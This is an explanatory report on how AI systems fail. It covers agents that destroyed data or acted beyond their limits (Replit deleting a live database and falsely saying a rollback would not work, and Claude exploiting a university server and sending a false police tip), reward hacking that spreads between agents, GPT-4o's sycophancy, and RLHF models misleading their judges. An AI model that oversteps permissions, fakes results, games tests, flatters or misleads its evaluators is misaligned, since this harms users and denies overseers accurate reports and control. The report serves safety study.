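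They disagreed most about whether such tests can predict anything about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. RobertM thinks the tests provide almost no evidence about it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that recent progress in AI rests on trends that researchers first found in toy systems and that held in large ones, and said he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. Those trends have predicted very well how a model's total error falls as the model grows. But the paper found no steady trend with size in how that error divides into bias and variance, so there is no such trend to extend to larger models.

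The team revised the blog post that accompanied the paper, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original, saying that they had written it too hastily and that parts of it were sloppy. The co-author who proposed the new term, "error incoherence", agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised post uses the new term, describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures rather than simply "evidence", and includes a new paragraph on the limits of the method. The abstract on the conference's page for *The Hot Mess of AI* also uses the new term, but still says that the results suggest a future of occasional industrial accidents.

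### From inconsistent errors to industrial accidents

The blog post's example of such an accident is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The argument for expecting failures like this is reasonable. A skilled planner with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, because it effectively pursues that goal. If highly capable models instead fail in scattered ways, that counts against their being skilled planners with wrong goals. A commenter who defended the paper on these grounds still called the evidence extremely weak.

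It is weak partly because all of the main tests had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that the models' training had pointed them towards it. They explain why this matters by splitting bias into two gaps. The first is between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the second is between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. As models become more capable, the first gap and the variance should both shrink. But greater capability can't close the second gap, which remains even when a model does exactly what its training rewarded. The researchers worry that this gap would come to make up most of the error where developers specify goals badly.

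Sycophancy can be a systematic error. A model that has fully learned that its raters prefer agreement will agree with them every time, so its error-incoherence would be close to 0. The same is true of reward hacking when a model has reliably learned which shortcut scores well. So even if the hot mess theory is right about incoherence, it gives no reason to worry less about the flattery and shortcuts that sceptics such as titotal also expect. Hägele and colleagues accept much of this, and recommend that researchers worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals.

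The theory suggests that random errors are less likely than bias to cause failures in many places at once, because such failures usually require many copies of a model to make the same mistake. If a thousand agents make unrelated mistakes on different days, the accidents are separate, and people can learn from the early ones. This is less reassuring where a single mistake can do serious harm, as at the nuclear plant or when an agent wipes a company's data, which has already happened.

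High variance also doesn't rule out the behavior people fear. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected came from a questionnaire. A system with real control over its own servers would count as highly incoherent if it resisted shutdown on some runs and accepted it on others, but resisting successfully once might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Signs from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest. It tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as coding agents, running each model five times on each of 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

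Many of the failures were consistent. For almost every bug, either all five of a model's repairs worked or none did. GPT-5 submitted a repair on every run, but only 44% of its repairs passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its repairs failed. The same happened with Llama 4 on 33 bugs, Claude on 7 and Gemini on 4.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the hot mess paper. If each run counts only as a pass or a fail, then every failure on a bug that a model never fixed is bias. Such bugs account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's, so variance can make up at most 32% of GPT-5's error and 20% of Llama 4's. The limit for Claude is 60%. Five runs per bug is a small sample, and an agent might fail in five different ways because a bug is too hard for it. Mehta therefore compared the failed repairs and found that those for the same bug were much more alike than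 those for unrelated bugs. This is a weak test, because any two attempts at the same bug will have something in common.

One individual case is more persuasive. A bug report for Astropy, a software library for astronomers, called for removing an automatic conversion of data. In all five runs, Claude read it as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning, and spent 30 to 50 steps on the wrong change. GPT-5 misread the report the same way and finished in about seven steps.

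Mehta's results are consistent with the finding about length and may support it slightly. A model's runs tended to be shorter on the bugs it failed every time, though the correlation was weak. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) also found a mixture of failures across 23 combinations of models and tests. In 14 of them, signs of uncertainty early in the reasoning were the best predictor of a wrong answer, which suggests that the model stuck to a mistaken line of reasoning. In the other nine, the uncertainty lasted to the end.

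Results on longer tasks often vary widely from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the same model could get very different scores on repeated runs of one task, partly because an agent that wasted its early steps had too few left to recover. But one model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. Results also varied a great deal in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents tried to rediscover published research findings.

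Forecasting is a clearer case of systematic error. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested tended to predict scientific advances too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years.

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence would at least be easy to spot, because it would show at every stage of development. Consistent errors are harder to spot. An overseer who suspected a random error would probably run the agent again and take agreement between the runs as a good sign, but GPT-5 failed all five runs on 19 of the 50 bugs. Mehta tried to prevent consistent errors by telling agents to explain their understanding of a bug, or to write a failing test, before they changed any code. Neither instruction made a significant difference.

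## AI agents that destroyed data by mistake, and how such accidents could grow

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent belonged to Replit, a service for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in ordinary language. The company was SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for people who sell software by subscription. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, posted about the project as he worked, so there is a detailed public record of the accident, though most of it is his own account.

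### The Replit accident

Lemkin loved Replit at first. He built a prototype in a few hours and didn't mind $607.70 in extra charges, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 18 July, however, he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports. He then found that Replit had deleted his production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

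SaaStr reports that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. After some of its database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands on the live data. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). The German technology site Heise reported that he still lost about 100 hours of work.

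The agent may not have known that its statement about the rollback was false, though SaaStr calls it a lie. The Stack points out that Replit's public documentation explained that a rollback also reverses changes to the database, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, TechTarget reports. Whether or not the agent knew, a customer who believed it would have given up on data that could still be recovered. Ignorance is a poorer explanation for the fake data and reports, which look more like reward hacking because they made broken software appear to work.

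The warnings failed because nothing in the system enforced them. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on the app could also delete customer records. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development data from live data, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation matters most because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions. SaaStr doubted that the changes would make a code freeze enforceable. On 20 July the agent had broken another freeze, seconds after Lemkin complained in public that nobody could enforce one.

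A few days later, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed files belonging to a user named Anurag Gupta, a case the software engineer Jack Vanlightly also describes. According to Gupta's analysis, the agent tried to create a folder and failed, but carried on as if the folder existed. Each file it then tried to move there overwrote the previous one.

### Claude on real websites

By 2026 agents were much more capable, and some of their mistakes affected organisations that had never chosen to use agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted real forms, or got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

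In one test, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, it found a script on the university's server that would return any file, including the script's own code. That code had a flaw that let Claude run commands on the server, which it did to finish its calculations. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

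Other cases were closer to clumsiness. A research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

The same model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.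 Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample text and was not trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four incidents it had already disclosed, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One outside partner had built all the tests, and the incidents involved several Claude models, so changing the model did not protect against a mistake in the test itself.

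None of these accidents came close to being a catastrophe. SaaStr recovered its data, the police lost almost nothing, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its October report as minimal.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Deleting a customer database can't kill thousands of people. An accident could do that only if AI agents controlled something dangerous, such as a power grid, a hospital's drug orders or a weapon, and the damage spread faster than people could stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how damage can spread that fast in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

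At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. A panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. A stuck valve and a misleading light are both ordinary faults, but together they led the operators to do the wrong thing for sensible reasons.

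Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or so rigidly that there is little time or slack in which to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetabling error. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In systems with both properties, Perrow thought, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, since each device is another part that can fail or give misleading signals.

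AI agents can increase both complexity and coupling. Claude's route through the university server connected a file-copying script to a calculation tool, which its designers presumably had not intended. Agents also tighten coupling by acting within seconds, whereas a tired employee who stops to ask a colleague creates some slack that helps keep a mistake small. In the Replit case, the shared database was the hidden connection, but the coupling was loose because people could wait a day before trying a rollback to recover the lost records.

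### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software can cause this kind of accident without any modern AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the accident in a 2013 order.

Knight had updated the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused an old software switch, which on the eighth server still activated a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on to do so. When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

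Each of these oversights had been harmless without the others. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the company hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers also began running the old function.

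Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. The stock market survived, partly because the losses fell mainly on one firm. The accident would have been harder to contain if many firms had run the same faulty program.

### Ten errors a day or ten thousand at once

Some simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose people around the world run a million agents, each of which takes 100 consequential actions a day, such as paying a bill or changing a live database. Suppose also that one action in ten million is a serious error. The expected number of serious errors is:

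1,000,000 × 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 a day

If the errors are independent, the daily number will stay close to 10, falling between 4 and 17 on about 97% of days and reaching 30 or more on roughly one day in 11,000 years. Errors that vary at random from run to run, the kind that raise error-incoherence, would fit this pattern best.

Now suppose that the only errors come from a shared fault, such as a bad update or a common misreading of some unusual event. It strikes on one day in 1,000 and causes one serious error in each of 10,000 agents. The average is still 10 a day, because 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10. If people can repair 50 serious errors a day, the two cases look like this:

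| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average serious errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| Errors on a typical day | 4 to 17 | 0 |
| Errors on the worst day in 1,000 | about 21 | 10,000 |
| Time needed to repair the worst day's errors | less than a day | 200 days |

The shared fault affects only 1% of the agents, and it can stay hidden for a long time. The chance that it doesn't strike in a given year is 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 69%, so the operator would probably see no errors that year. An operator whose agents made independent errors would see about 3,650 of them in the same year and could learn from each one.

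These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But shared faults have overwhelmed repair crews before. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but people had to fix many of the machines by hand, so airlines were still cancelling flights days later.

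Losing 10,000 customer lists at once would not be a catastrophe. But if AI agents made 10,000 simultaneous errors in hospitals or electricity networks, many people could die, especially if engineers needed those networks, or the same agents, to make the repairs.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together by copying each other, even without sharing an update. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

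Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. But in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents may partly have been imitating a method that works, but the label also mattered. They were much more likely to copy the same cheat when it was marked "accepted" than when it was marked "rejected".

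In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

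The effect also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the effect appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. The spread matters most for estimating how often accidents will happen, because one agent's failure can raise the chance of failure in the agents around it.

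### Nobody checks the whole system

People often hope that a team of agents will catch mistakes that one agent would miss. If eight agents each had an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, all eight would miss it only about once in 15,000 times. But that works only if each of them looks for it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams often don't. (One of the colleagues is Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory.)

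In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, a missed case would be fatal, and the program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

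With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. That is about 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was around 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two other models.

The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Those differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The figure may be somewhat too high, because another AI model identified the behaviours from the transcripts with access to the outcome of each run.

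Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This remedy was also the most reliable when agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. But the gap there was smaller, only 3 points for Mythos Preview, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

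### Backups, permissions and the example of aviation

There are good reasons to expect accidents to stay limited. They tend to be easier to notice than a hidden plan, since a database's users can see that it is missing. Backups can undo a lot of damage, and an agent can't delete a database it has no permission to touch. Backups and permission limits work whether the agent is careless, confused or trying to raise its score. Companies can also release an update to a small group of agents first. If only 100 of the 10,000 agents in the earlier example had received the bad update when it failed, people could have repaired the damage in two days.

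AI companies have reacted quickly to some of their own accidents. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. After the October report, the company cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal, the safeguards blocked every reported case when Anthropic tried them, though known cases are easier to block than new ones.

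However, accidents aren't always noticed right away. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. Its first search for cybersecurity incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, from January 2026. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious as those four.

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. Investigators recover flight recorders and publish the causes of crashes, pilots can report near misses in confidence, and regulators can order a repair to every aircraft of the same type. Flying has become far safer as a result. Even Perrow, who wanted to abandon nuclear power, put airliners among the systems that people could go on improving. Other researchers go further and argue that well-run organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, can operate complex, tightly coupled systems with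 very few accidents.

But this kind of learning usually starts with a crash and needs time before the next one. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. Regulators warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and less than five months later the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, which they could do in time only because a sensor had to fail on each aircraft separately, so the fault did not hit every aircraft on the same afternoon.

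## The flattering version of GPT-4o and why its makers released it

An AI system can do harm without acting itself if people act on what it tells them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was far more flattering than the old one. The company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. OpenAI had not intended to make the model more flattering, but the new version had done well on most of the company's checks, partly because people enjoyed the flattery.

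### A new reward from users

OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality since May 2024. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes them. Staff train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight staff give each signal shapes the finished model.

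For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan, and the model can either criticise or praise it. The main reward is 0.8 for criticism and 0.6 for praise, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is 0.6 for criticism and 0.9 for praise.

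| Weight on users' thumbs | Score for criticism | Score for praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The model learns to criticise if users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for less than 40% of the total reward, and to praise if they count for more. Two adjustments that are harmless on their own can together push the ratings' weight above 40%.

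OpenAI admits that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

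### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. The company then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users of the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

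The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good results and released the model because the users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial measured whether users approved of the model's answers, which was almost the same thing that training had rewarded, so it was a less independent check on the training than it appeared. In the invented example, a model that switched from criticism to praise would raise its average thumbs score from 0.6 to 0.9, and the trial would record this fault as an improvement. The errors in the reward and in the trial were correlated because both came from users' preference for agreement.

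The model could mislead OpenAI in this way without knowing that a trial existed or caring whether it passed, though the company's figures might have looked the same if it had been scheming. (Researchers have also shown in a controlled experiment that training for approval can mislead human judges.)

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The promise about testers' impressions matters most because it would have stopped this release, but it depends on managers being willing to delay a product that does well on nearly every measure.

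### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Science, found that people neither dislike flattery nor ignore it. If they did either, the thumbs-up reward would have done little damage. The team first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The team chose only posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

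The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do, and the rest got one that agreed less readily. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict.

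Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again. They rated its answers about 9% better, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study. A reward based on users' ratings would reflect this preference.

Sycophancy can mislead people even if they don't want praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a perfectly rational person who tells an AI a guess and receives examples in return. If the AI picks examples to fit the guess, and the person assumes they are a fair sample, each example makes the person more confident without giving any information about whether the guess is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, such a person gets no closer to the truth however long the conversation lasts.

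They tested the idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, with an AI supplying further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". When the new sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When they came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaving as it normally does, 5.9% did. People whose AI had instructions to be enthusiastic did no worse, at 11.8%, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than a gushing tone. The puzzle is a hard case, however, because when a guess is narrower than the true rule, no example that fits the guess can disprove it.

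Results from a wider range of decisions are more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided without one. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the AI to drive people further apart. A more sycophantic version helped less, but it still didn't make choices more extreme than they were without AI.

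The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a more critical one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI. A flattering adviser may well be worse than an honest one but better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also new to each problem, so even a one-sided adviser could tell them something they didn't know. Such an adviser would presumably help less if they had been thinking about the decision for months.

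There is no clear sign that sycophancy is getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no steady rise in sycophancy over time. Their participants also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that companies gain little by adding more flattery. But models differ in high-stakes conversations. The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site, reported that in April 2026 researchers in New York and London found that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised people to get help. Companies have released newer models since then.

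### Lawsuits over harm to users

OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Most of the best-known suits concern GPT-4o's general behaviour, not just the few days of the April update. Seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). One of the earliest cases concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

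A San Francisco court is handling twelve of the cases together. The plaintiffs allege a "sycophantic design". *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) lists several questions that courts have yet to settle, including whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not a product when it asked a Florida court in October 2026 to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

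In the same month, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

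### Flattering advice to people with power

To cause a catastrophe, flattery would probably have to sway someone whose decisions affect millions of people. How AI might do this is conjecture, but human flattery has done it. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials knew their superiors wanted to hear about record harvests and might punish anyone who reported less. They reported grain that did not exist, the state took its share based on those figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The false reports were only one of the causes, but officials didn't need to intend a famine to contribute to it, and many were probably just trying to stay out of trouble.

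An AI adviser could mislead a military commander through the selection of evidence that Batista and Griffiths describe. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbouring country is about to attack, and asks an AI to search thousands of intelligence reports. The AI returns three that fit the commander's suspicion. Each is the kind of report that is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming. A commander who took them for a fair and independent sample would multiply the odds by four each time, and the estimated chance of an attack would rise like this:

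50% → 80% → 94% → 98%

But if the pile is large enough to contain three such reports whether or not an attack is coming, the commander has learned nothing from them. A careful commander would probably wait for more information at 50%, but might recommend striking first at 98%.

The head of an AI company who wants to release a new model before a competitor does might ask an AI to summarise the safety evidence. That evidence might be mixed, as OpenAI's was in April 2025, when the metrics were good but a few testers were uneasy. A sycophantic assistant could easily describe the testers' unease as a matter of taste. If the new model then turned out to seek power, people might be unable to withdraw it.

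There are reasons to doubt that AI would make such decisions worse. Powerful people have always had flatterers. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers on the internet, who, unlike a president's staff, have no reason to please anyone. The AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment at least raised some arguments against the user's view, which a frightened minister might not do.

Leaders know that their staff want to please them and can discount the praise, but they may be less wary of software. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Aides who would once have disagreed with the leader might also consult the same AI, and if they put their questions in the leader's terms, they would get the same answer.

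### Why OpenAI could reverse it so quickly

Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI caught and corrected the GPT-4o failure. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night staff changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

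Several features of the case made this possible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people met the problem at once and could compare examples publicly. The flattery was also crude, and people spot strong sycophancy easily. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations above restrained ones. OpenAI ran the model on its own systems and could still restore the old version, which mattered because new instructions alone might not have been enough. The Decoder (2025) reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said sycophancy becomes part of a model once it has been trained in.

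A commander who consulted an AI model in secret would have few of these advantages. Hardly anyone else would see the conversation, and an answer supporting a plan the commander already found sensible would not sound like flattery. Restoring an older model would not stop an attack that had already begun.

The quick reversal removed only the most obvious flattery from ChatGPT. The restored version of GPT-4o stayed in use, and in January 2026 Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked it about reducing her medication. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that it drew up a schedule for stopping the drug and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She told ChatGPT at least 158 times that she was worried. In some exchanges it reassured her, when her parents argue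 it should have sent her to a doctor. She died in February. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after withdrawing the flattering update.

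## An experiment in which training for approval taught models to mislead their judges

OpenAI could not tell how much of the approval for its new GPT-4o came from better answers and how much from flattery. Researchers had already measured the gap between approval and correctness on tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval and then asked people to judge their work. People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. Other researchers later found serious faults in part of the experiment, though newer work has produced a similar effect without those faults.

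### Two tasks and hurried judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a "reward model" to predict people's ratings. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a text and argued for its choice. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The judges were 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

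The training used automatic substitutes in place of these judges. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. This crude reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched each other.

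| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in programming. The judges hadn't become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the team rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem lay in what the reward measured.

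### What the models learned

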